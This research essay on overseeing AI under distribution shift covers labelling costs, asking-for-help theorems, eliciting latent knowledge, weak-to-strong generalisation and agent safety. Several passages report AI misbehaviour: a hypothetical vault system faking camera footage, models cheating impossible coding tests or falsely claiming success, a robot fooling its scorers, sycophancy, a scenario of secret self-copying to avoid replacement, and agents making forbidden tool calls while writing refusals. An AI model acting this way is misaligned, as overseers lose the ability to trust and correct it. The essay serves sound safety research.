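Ye and Benton count grades but don't estimate what they would cost. The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 grades, roughly a fiftieth of the number for direct training, so direct training used about 150,000. If a human expert needed 20 minutes to read a story and write a proper critique, and worked 1,800 hours a year, direct training would take about 28 years. Recovering the full gap with a third as many grades would take nine years. Recovering 80 per cent of it with a twentieth as many would take about 17 months, so the last fifth of the gap would take more than five times as much work as the rest.

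Thirty experts could share nine years of work and finish in about four months. But they would disagree with each other, and the experiments don't show how that would affect the proxy. Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points, but random variation of that kind averages out over thousands of grades. People have lasting differences of taste, and they may write very short critiques when they are tired. A model also returns a batch of grades quickly, whereas training might have to wait weeks for people to finish each round.

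The experiments did not test whether the loop works when the expert is weaker than the policy. The model standing in for the expert was the stronger one in both settings, so the experiments tested what happens when good judgements are scarce, not when people judge wrongly. Ye and Benton ran only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and they acknowledge that a language model is a simplification of a human expert.

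### Asking only about unfamiliar cases

An expert's time might be better used if the model flagged only unfamiliar inputs for labelling. Ye and Benton tested a mild form of this. They chose examples for the critiques by how much the proxy's repeated scores varied, or by how far it disagreed with the expert, instead of at random. Neither method improved the proxy's agreement with the expert. But they were picking five or ten examples from a pool of about 100 to put into instructions, so even a good choice could make little difference.

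Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley, has built a research agenda around the idea that a system should notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. He argues that shift is unavoidable for a system that works in the world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) formalises the idea. A learner makes T decisions in a row, and at each one it can either act on its own or ask a mentor and do what the mentor would do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm, and the learner never observes that chance. The goal is a learner that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help with a shrinking share of its decisions.

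Their first theorem is that this is impossible in general, even if the inputs are i.i.d., so that their distribution never shifts. For example, inputs might be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe, on average 1 in 40,000. Asking about one section gives no information about any other. If the learner makes a million decisions and asks the mentor 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will choose wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then less than one in 70,000, although the mentor would have run no risk.

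To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues need the mentor's behaviour to follow a learnable pattern. The learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Rules such as "brake if the gap is shorter than c", with c unknown, are simple enough provided that the inputs are not too concentrated in one place. They also assume what they call local generalisation. If the mentor's action for input x′ is applied to another input x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's action for x by at most

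L · (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. An action that was right for one case is then nearly as safe for a very similar case.

The algorithm combines random labelling with a test for unfamiliarity. It queries the mentor at random times and gives more weight to the policies that would have given the same answer. Before each action, it compares the current input with earlier inputs on which the mentor took the action it has selected. If the closest one is further away than a threshold r, it queries the mentor, and otherwise it acts. A wrong action can then add at most L × r to the risk. With L = 2 and r = 0.001, for example, 50 wrong actions add at most 10 percentage points. Lowering r makes errors less dangerous but increases the number of queries.

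With a suitable choice of r, the gap between learner and mentor in the total chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, and so does the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help. This theorem compares the two on the same inputs, so it does not count the harm done when the learner's own actions lead it into worse situations than the mentor would have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes that limitation by letting actions determine which situations come next and comparing the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have received from the same starting point. The average shortfall per step still goes to zero. This result covers the kind of shift that made plain imitation fail, and the learner doesn't need to be reset after a mistake.

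The number of questions grows more slowly than T, but only just. If a case is described by n numbers, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the earlier paper and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the later one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million decisions give these figures:

| Numbers describing each case (n) | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
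| 1 | 100,000 | 31,600 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

For n = 10, the later bound falls to one question per hundred decisions only after about 10⁴⁴ decisions, because familiar examples have to cover the space of possible cases. Ten examples can cover a line at intervals of a tenth, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes ten billion. Plaut and colleagues say that the bound grows barely more slowly than T when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. These are upper limits for the worst case, and real inputs may cluster in a small part of the space. The learner also starts with no examples, and Plaut and colleagues expect that initial data could improve the figures significantly. The labels on D could serve as that data.

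### Can a system tell what is unfamiliar?

The theorems assume that the learner can measure exactly how far a new case is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has. The distance also has to reflect the differences that matter. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would still treat the two as nearly the same, and the learner would copy the wrong action from one to the other. A suitable measure would put them far apart, but somebody would have to know about the jump to build it.

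Plaut and colleagues tested several ways of deciding when an agent should ask for help in CoinRun, the video game in which agents learned to run to the wall instead of the coin. The help came from a mentor trained on levels with the coin in new places. Sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did not work well, which makes sense because coins, walls and platforms all look just as they did in training and only their arrangement has changed. Asking for help after spending a while on a level without finishing it worked better. But this rule calls the mentor only after something has already gone wrong, so the help would come too late wherever the first mistake does the most harm.

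A model's uncertainty might replace the measure of distance. Plaut and other co-authors found that the probabilities chat models assign to multiple-choice answers are poorly calibrated but still help predict which answers are correct. That may be enough to pick out questions that a model is likely to get wrong. It is less likely to help with an agent that has learned the wrong goal, since an agent that heads for the wall need not be uncertain about where the wall is.

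In the earlier spam filter example, all of the new user's mail resembles the training data, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would never request labels for the newsletters that this user wants to read. In the subscription forecasting example, a detector would request labels for every question if it took account of the year, and for none if it ignored the year.

The labels that a detector requests are also not a random sample of D*, so the zero-error bound doesn't apply to them. Suppose that out of a million cases a detector sends 50,000 to people and the model answers the other 950,000. Even perfect labels for the 50,000 wouldn't show how often the model is wrong on the rest, so people also need to label a random sample of the cases that the detector let through. If they label 3,000 of those and find no errors, then under the bound, the model could still be wrong on up to 950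 of the 950,000. This sample adds only 6 per cent to the labelling bill, and it can reveal failures that the detector misses, including the spam filter's.

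## What if people cannot label deployment questions correctly?

In the experiments above, the judgements were scarce but usually right. But people often want a model's help with questions they answer badly themselves.

Some labelling errors do little harm. If people tick the wrong box at random in one case in five, a network with enough labels can still learn the right answer, because it remains the most common answer to questions of that kind. A misconception that labellers share does not average out in this way. Let h be the fraction of D* that people label wrongly, and a the fraction on which the model's answer differs from theirs. The model can be wrong only where the label is wrong or where it departs from the label, and it must be wrong wherever it agrees with a wrong label. So

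h − a ≤ model's error on D* ≤ h + a

If the mistakes follow a pattern, more labels make a smaller and push the model's error rate towards h, not towards zero.

### Predictable but worse

Suppose a government wants to know which of its new building projects will finish on time. D holds the records of 50,000 finished projects, and D* consists of the projects that start this year. Forecasters who have read a few pages of background mislabel 20 per cent of the projects in D*, mostly because they trust official timetables. A model trained on their labels disagrees with them on at most 2 per cent of cases, so it is wrong on between 18 and 22 per cent. A network trained directly on D turns out to be wrong on 12 per cent.

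Nobody could have known the 12 per cent figure in advance, because the projects had not finished and a test on old projects puts no limit on errors about new ones. The labelled route is more predictable but gives worse forecasts. It is not fully predictable either, because the team can measure the 2 per cent with fresh labels but has to take the 20 per cent from the forecasters' record on earlier projects and assume that the forecasters are no worse at judging this year's.

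A developer who cares about average accuracy may still prefer the direct network despite the risk of failure. Suppose the network has a one in ten chance of getting 60 per cent of the new projects wrong, and otherwise gets 12 per cent wrong. Its expected error rate is then 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 60 = 16.8 per cent, which is below the 18 per cent that the imitator achieves at best. A government that could not survive one very bad year might still choose the imitator.

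Testing both models against the forecasters' labels would wrongly rank the imitator above the direct network. The imitator disagrees with the labels on 2 per cent of cases. If the direct network and the forecasters make unrelated mistakes on these yes-or-no questions, the network disagrees with the labels on about 27 per cent, and in most of those cases the network is right.

We can now put numbers on the competitiveness condition, that people who have not learned from D must label D* at least as well as a model trained on it. If m is the direct network's error rate on D*, the labelled route is certain to match it only when

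h + a ≤ m

If m is 12 per cent and a is 2 per cent, the forecasters would have to cut their error rate from 20 per cent to at most 10 per cent, without the 50,000 records that give the network its advantage.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

The records might help because they contain a fact that somebody could write down, such as the average delay on railway projects. The forecasters could then read it and improve. But the network may also have learned thousands of weak patterns in invoices and staffing that together indicate a contractor is in trouble, and people may be unable to extract or confirm them.

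In 2020, Christiano called knowledge of this second kind inaccessible information. He counts information as accessible if people can check it using other things they can check, or if a model trained on checkable questions reports it correctly without further labels. For example, people can check what a bank statement shows, but if somebody may have falsified it, they can't as easily check how much money is in the account. Likewise, they can tell whether an argument convinces them, but not always whether it is correct.

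Networks may acquire such knowledge because it helps them predict things that people do check. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts positions many days ahead, which they can check against the sky. But nobody there could label answers to a question about gravity, even if the network's calculations contained something equivalent to it.

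Christiano thinks that people who ignore inaccessible information will lose out to systems that use it. He compares them to a company that makes every decision by testing two options and keeping the one that scores better on something easy to measure. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience and its research would stop. It would then lose to a rival that took those things into account.

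Christiano says this becomes a safety problem only if three things are true: people care about facts they can't check, those facts give a competitive advantage, and some AI systems can use them in pursuit of long-term goals. The last condition could hold even if nobody can train a system to aim for human flourishing. A system trained to maximise a measured reward over the next 50 minutes might go on to maximise it over 50 years, using everything it has learned. The danger arises if any long-term goal that rewards gaining influence is accessible, whereas people need information about how well things are really going for them to be accessible.

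Christiano describes this argument as informal and thinks it may have gaps. He does not know whether predictions about the distant future are accessible, since a model that forecasts tomorrow well may not forecast next year well. A reader pointed out that even a correct answer of this kind is of little use to people who cannot tell it from an incorrect one. That objection applies to the building forecasts, because the forecasters had no good reason to defer to the network until the projects finished, even though it was right more often than they were.

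### The diamond and the camera

The problem is sharpest when people lack a simple fact that the model has almost certainly worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence whose footage they rate highest.

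Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it still in place. The footage looks perfect, so people rate it highly. But to predict that footage correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts when people ask.

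Labelling a random sample of the vault's plans doesn't solve this, because people would watch the faked footage and write "the diamond is safe", and a model trained on their labels would learn to write the same. The alternative is to collect labels where people can be confident, for instance from runs in which a weaker AI tampers with the camera clumsily. A model could fit those labels by reporting what the system has worked out about the diamond, or by predicting what a person would conclude from the footage. Both fit equally well if the labels contain no mistakes, but if people sometimes mislabel a case, predicting their conclusions fits better because it also predicts their mistakes.

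More cameras and more attentive labellers would help for a time. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are worth installing, but they don't want to depend on them because a capable enough planner might fool every sensor. They want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. The example therefore shows that correct labels on easy cases do not guarantee honest answers on hard ones, but it does not show how often real networks would go wrong.

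### Research that reviewers misjudge

AI developers may soon face this problem themselves if they use AI agents to research how to make the next generation of AI safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus at a glance, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise tasks, which they define as fuzzy tasks "for which human judgement is systematically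 flawed".

Alignment research has many questions that people cannot label correctly, because researchers cannot directly measure what they want to know. When they try to make a model more capable, they can run it on a benchmark, change the training and run it again. But they can't find out whether a model would do serious harm by giving it the opportunity and waiting. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from the results about the real system.

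Somebody must also combine the results into an overall estimate of risk, and the results may share a flaw. Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and that ten papers each provide evidence that triples the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, those odds rise to 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of a hidden goal is then about 5 per cent. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time won't find the problem, because each may be sound on its own terms.

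Human researchers misjudge evidence too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Physicists had time to correct this error because nothing terrible happened in the meantime. But if developers release a dangerous AI system because of a mistaken safety assessment, they may not get a second attempt.

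Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes by AI agents to be harder to find than mistakes by people, mainly because developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of. This training discourages the errors that judges notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss.

Whether this makes matters worse depends on what replaces the errors that training removes. Suppose work contains 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones. They catch 74 and miss 26. If training turns all 74 into correct work, 26 errors remain, and the next review misses about 17 of them. Reviewers now catch a much smaller share of the errors, but they also miss fewer than before. If training instead turns half of the 74 into subtle errors and the other half into correct work, 63 errors remain and the next review misses about 50. So the argument is strongest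 for tasks where convincing work is easier to produce than correct work.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers used to human errors might not think to check the file name.

Bowkis and colleagues consider distribution shift the less worrying problem, because developers can keep training a model on deployment data. This is very close to labelling a sample of D*, and it deals with the shift, but people still have to decide which answers in that data are right.

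### What the misbehaviour figures show

Bowkis and colleagues argue that current models already produce misleading work, citing two figures from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's testing. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29 per cent of the time that it had finished.

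The 29 per cent figure comes from a single impossible programming task set by Apollo Research, an outside organisation whose results OpenAI included in the GPT-5.5 card. On the same task, GPT-5.4 made false claims in 7 per cent of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour. The 45 per cent rate for Opus 4.7 is the same as for the earlier Opus 4.6, according to a summary of Anthropic's card on the website AllThings.How. An instruction not to cheat cut the rate to 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6, according to the same summary. On these figures, OpenAI's model got worse at its default settings, while Anthropic's stayed the same by default but responded much more to an instruction not to cheat.

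Both results support the claim that models will fake success when they can't achieve it, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers will be fooled. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise any claim of success as false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today, but they worry about later agents on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Newer models still need checking. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-5.6 that the model is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work.

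### Easier to check than to do

Many valuable tasks are much easier to check than to do. A computer may take years to find the factors of a very large number, but it can check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them together. An editor may recognise a good story without being able to write one. On such tasks, people can label the model's proposals as right or wrong instead of producing the right answer themselves. Then h becomes the rate at which they misjudge a proposal, which may be far lower than their error rate when they work alone. A model trained this way can do better than its labellers, and the competitiveness condition is much easier to meet.

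Some questions also become easy to check with time. Developers can score a model's forecasts about next month once the month is over, then retrain the model. Repeated correction like this lets a field recover from bad judgements, as physics did. But it is slow for questions about 2040, and the government in the example would learn which projects were late only after paying for them.

The advantage of checking also depends on what the answer claims. If a model claims that a vault has a weakness, it can demonstrate a theft, and people can see whether the diamond is gone. A claim that the vault has no weakness can't be demonstrated this way, so people have to judge whether the search was thorough. Safety assessments mostly make this second kind of claim. Checking is further limited because a model can sometimes tamper with the tests meant to make its work easy to check, as the impossible coding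 tasks show.

So the reply covers a good deal of programming and mathematics, and much of the work of making models more capable, but less of the work of showing that they are safe. For the tasks it leaves out, Bowkis and colleagues see two options. Developers can train on easier tasks and rely on the model to generalise, or help people judge better, for example by having AI systems debate in front of them. To test either option, researchers need tasks that ordinary judges get wrong but whose correct answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that only experts can judge, and finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in the model's training data.

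## How well do models generalise to questions nobody has labelled?

Developers can also leave the hard questions unlabelled. They train a model on questions whose answers people know and rely on it to generalise to the rest. This requires nothing beyond the usual training, and ordinary machine learning already depends on it. In the building projects example, it also gave better forecasts than people's labels did. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, acknowledged in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that generalisation had worked remarkably well so far. His example was InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, which also followed them in foreign languages.

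### Honest answers and expected answers

Christiano described the simplest version of this plan, which he calls the naive training strategy, in a 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A developer trains one AI system to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice wired $1,000 to the owner's bank account. The training answers cover only questions that people can answer reliably.

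The developer hopes that the system will answer other questions using everything it knows. Suppose it buys a company's shares because it has inferred that the executives have spent a month in merger talks. If somebody asks what is happening at the company, it should mention the talks and the likely merger. It only has to tell people what it knows about the world, not explain its own decision.

A system that does this follows what Christiano calls the intended policy, which is to answer honestly and as well as it can. A system following the instrumental policy gives whatever answers score well in training. If the score measures agreement with human labels, that means predicting what a person would say. The two policies lead to the same answers wherever people are right. Asked about the merger, a system following the instrumental policy would give whatever answer an outsider would guess. Changing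 the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem, because a system could learn to exploit the new rule too.

The hope is that the intended policy, answering honestly, is simpler than predicting what a person would answer. The system already has a model of the world, so to answer honestly it may only need to translate part of that model into words. To predict a person's answer, it must also work out what the person would notice and conclude. If training favours simple solutions, this difference gives the honest policy an advantage.

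Christiano gives two reasons why training might still produce the instrumental policy. One is the problem from the vault example, that predictable errors in the labels favour a system that predicts the labellers. A rough calculation shows how much extra complexity this can offset. Suppose people label 100,000 yes-or-no questions and get 2 per cent wrong, in a pattern that a good model of the labellers could predict exactly. Someone who knew only the honest answers would need about 14,000 bits of extra information to reconstruct the labels. A learner that weighs each bit of misfit against a bit of complexity will prefer the model of the labellers if it takes fewer than 14,000 extra bits (under two kilobytes) to specify. With an error rate of 0.02 per cent, the figure falls to about 275 bits. Real training doesn't make exactly this trade, but the calculation shows why careful labelling helps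 even when it can't remove every error.

His other reason is that a system must already be able to predict people if it trades shares or deals with customers. It could reuse that ability to predict the labellers' answers, whereas it might have to learn from scratch how to translate its own calculations into English. Honesty could then be the more complicated solution, even with perfect labels.

Some trained systems already behave in ways that fit the instrumental policy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes language models trained on human feedback that match their answers to the user's stated views, whether or not those views are true. It also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw but learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab to the people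 scoring it.

Christiano had long avoided the naive strategy because he feared this outcome. He said that, among the machine-learning researchers he had talked to, many who were optimistic about alignment expected capable models to generalise in the intended way, while many alignment researchers doubted that any such project could succeed. He wanted to find the simplest case where it fails before deciding that the problem was hard. He had tried to design a training method that avoids both problems. He didn't think he had succeeded, but he was fairly optimistic that somebody could.

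### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this hope in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They argued that a model capable of writing a complicated program should also be able to judge whether the program does what the user asked. Labels would then only have to draw out this ability, not teach it, and flawed labels might be good enough for that.

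"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses a small model in place of people to test whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. The small model was trained on correct answers and then labelled new questions, and a much larger model was trained on those labels. The larger model was also trained separately on correct answers, to measure how well it could do. The paper reports the performance gap recovered, which is the fraction of the gap between the small model's score and the larger model's best score that the larger model closed when trained on the small model's labels.

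On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically closed about half of the gap between the teacher's score and the score GPT-4 could reach. For example, if the teacher scores 60 per cent and GPT-4 could reach 90, GPT-4 scores 75. It is wrong on 25 per cent of the questions and its labels are wrong on 40 per cent, so by the inequality from the last section it disagrees with its labels on at least 15 per cent. So a model doesn't always learn its teacher's mistakes, even if they follow a pattern. When Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that encouraged confident predictions, GPT-4 closed nearly 80 per cent of the gap.

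Results were much worse when the large model had to learn which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants. No method worked in every setting. Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons their experiments were probably too easy. First, a large model may not already represent how a small model goes wrong, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, so they will find it easier to copy human errors. This is Christiano's concern about reusing machinery. Second, the large model had already read a great deal of human writing at the level it was supposed to reach, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

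Later theory has clarified when weak-to-strong generalisation succeeds. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the strong student is limited mainly by the quality of its weak teacher and by the training objective. The teacher must generalise well and be well calibrated, and too much training on its labels makes the student fit the teacher's errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect as drawing out features the student already has. It leaves open whether the student stays as good on tasks its teacher did not label, which is what matters under distribution shift.

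By July 2026, researchers were also using the idea to save computing time. Reinforcement learning is expensive for large models, so Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, ran it on a small model and passed on the benefit. For an answer y to a question x, they compared the small model's probabilities before and after its training:

shift(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

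The shift is positive for answers that training made the small model more likely to give. Using it as a reward raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 56.7 to 63.1 per cent. Training the same model to imitate the small one, which scored 51.3 per cent, lowered its score to about 50, so plain imitation can make a strong model worse. But the small model had learned from problems whose answers a computer can check. The experiment therefore shows how to pass on a correct signal efficiently, and doesn't test what happens when the small model's training signal is wrong.

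### From easy questions to hard ones

The naive strategy uses correct answers to easy questions instead of flawed answers to hard ones. It succeeds if the model then answers hard questions well, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions in the same subject about as well as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found the same year that reward models could generalise to harder problems even where models trained to produce the answers did not.

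These studies mostly used human judgements of difficulty, such as school grade. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured what is difficult for models. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and fitted a formula that psychologists use for school tests:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the difficulty, and a 73 per cent chance when its ability is one point higher. The researchers sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

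The models generalised best to questions close in difficulty to those they were trained on. Training helped less as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than it had without training. The results were broadly consistent across seven models, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not give steady improvement across the whole range of difficulty.

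Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty poorly predict which questions are difficult for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, but in several other sets longer answers went with slightly easier questions. This makes the results harder to apply to the naive strategy, because people label the questions they find easy. Some of the questions they leave out may be easy for the model, so generalisation to those could work better than the experiment suggests. Others may be much harder for the model than anything people labelled, and human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which are which.

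### Harder tests for the hopeful methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), a group that included researchers at Anthropic, examined whether earlier successes depended on convenient test data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they argue that the usual data sets have three properties that real problems often lack: no feature of the examples stands out to the model more than truth does, true and false examples are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built data sets without each of these properties.

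They used Llama 3.1 models with no training after their initial training on text, and asked whether given statements were true. In one of the prompting methods, the model labelled some examples, then used those labels in the prompt as a guide for labelling more, and repeated the process. Other methods used a probe, a simple linear formula that computes a truth score from the model's internal activity. To build a probe without labels, they recorded this activity for each statement once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in which the two recordings get confident and opposite scores. Principal component analysis takes the direction in which the differences between the recordings vary most. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, they also ran methods that had the correct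 labels for the hard questions.

A feature that competes with truth can cause large errors. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution of two to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the answers, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The professor's opinion probably had the largest effect because it was the most salient feature. An instrumental policy would report what humans believe, so this feature matters most for Christiano's worry. However, these tests read out what was already in the models, so they don't show which policy further training would produce.

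The methods' labels also often tracked a different property from the one in the prompt. For prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. For prompts about whether online comments were sexually explicit, all but one gave labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

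Unequal numbers of true and false examples had a less consistent effect. On the mathematics problems, the two probes built without labels worked about as well as usual, or better, when all the training solutions were wrong, and much worse when all were right. In a second test, the methods had to detect malicious sequences of computer commands, which are rare in real use. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it would rank a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, every method that used those examples scored 0.75 or less. The easy-to-hard probe, which is trained on comparisons between numbers instead, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one.

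The third test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give middling scores to the opinions and confident scores only to the mathematics. The team measured the share of variation in the scores that came from the mathematics problems. This share is 50 per cent if a method is as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, and no method that lacked the correct labels reached 60 per cent. Several of these methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so accuracy on answerable questions did not mean that their confidence could be trusted on unanswerable ones.

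Combining methods helped only a little. The team trained probes on both labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones. They also pooled the scores of 128 or 256 probes, weighting each probe by its agreement with the others or its performance on the easy examples. Some combinations improved on the original methods. For instance, pooled principal-component probes were the only ones whose scores depended more on accuracy than on political leaning when the question was about accuracy. But no combination did well on all three challenges.

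These results don't rule out generalisation from easy questions. The team did not test fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods, and the models were far less capable than the leading ones of 2026. The data sets also have flaws. Some methods separated mathematics from politics simply because the two looked different, and more than half of the safe command sequences, but none of the malicious ones, contained commands written by a weaker model. Even so, the experiments show that a method can do well on standard tests and badly after a fairly small change to the data. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method might fail unnoticed if developers used it to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people can't see.

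### Answers in chat and actions in use

In the examples so far, models have only answered questions, but developers increasingly deploy them as agents. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that supplies it with information, carries out its commands and often keeps notes for it. Developers have trained and tested much of a model's safe behaviour in conversation, so deploying it as an agent is another distribution shift.

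Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one example, the model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to say whether it will. An agent in that position would instead find a cheerful email about the new version among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would point out the opportunity to copy itself or offer a yes-or-no choice. The agent would have to notice the email, work out what it means, and carry out any escape through many ordinary steps, seeing the result of each before taking the next.

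They also question whether a model can report its future behaviour accurately. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, even when the meaning stays the same. If it gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be wrong about what it would do there.

Some direct evidence shows that models behave differently in chat than as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests when they ran as agents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) changed only whether the model could use tools. The same prompts that led to full refusals in text led to many more violations once tools were available. In some runs the model wrote a refusal but made the forbidden tool call anyway,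 so a reviewer who read only its replies would have judged it safe.

Safety training shows the same gap. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that became misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their training rewards. They gave one of these models standard training on human feedback. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Developers who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

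Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary and that nobody knows how large the gap generally is. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites work by Plaut showing that safety training persists in agents through later training for helpfulness, although the balance between safety and helpfulness differs from that in chat.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support including agentic tasks in safety training as a remedy. However, developers who sell access to a model can't train on every scaffold that customers build around it, because they don't control those scaffolds. Realistic agentic training also takes more computing power, and people find a long sequence of actions much harder to judge than a short reply.

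There may also be a deeper obstacle to covering many tasks by training on a few. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than competent behaviour does. For example, if a drone can fly straight to its destination, moving the destination by a metre hardly changes the route. But if the drone also has to avoid a crowd, the same change may mean that it should pass on the left instead of the right.

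They make this precise with a constant L, the most that the right controller can change per unit of change in the task. Suppose two possible controllers agree on a training task and neither changes faster than L. On a new task at distance d from that one, they can differ by up to

2 · L · d

so a larger L means that the training task reveals less about the new one. For a class of simple linear systems, Slutzky and colleagues prove that L can be arbitrarily larger when the controller must withstand the worst disturbance than when it can ignore safety. The result holds however well the controller does on the training tasks.

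Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers, using a linear system, a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent that handled customer records. Agents learned from both kinds of teacher about equally easily on the training tasks, but on new tasks those with safe teachers made considerably larger imitation errors. They measured how far an agent's actions were from its teacher's, not how often accidents happened, and some departures from a safe teacher may be harmless. Their findings still suggest that training on more tasks of the same kinds may not be enough.

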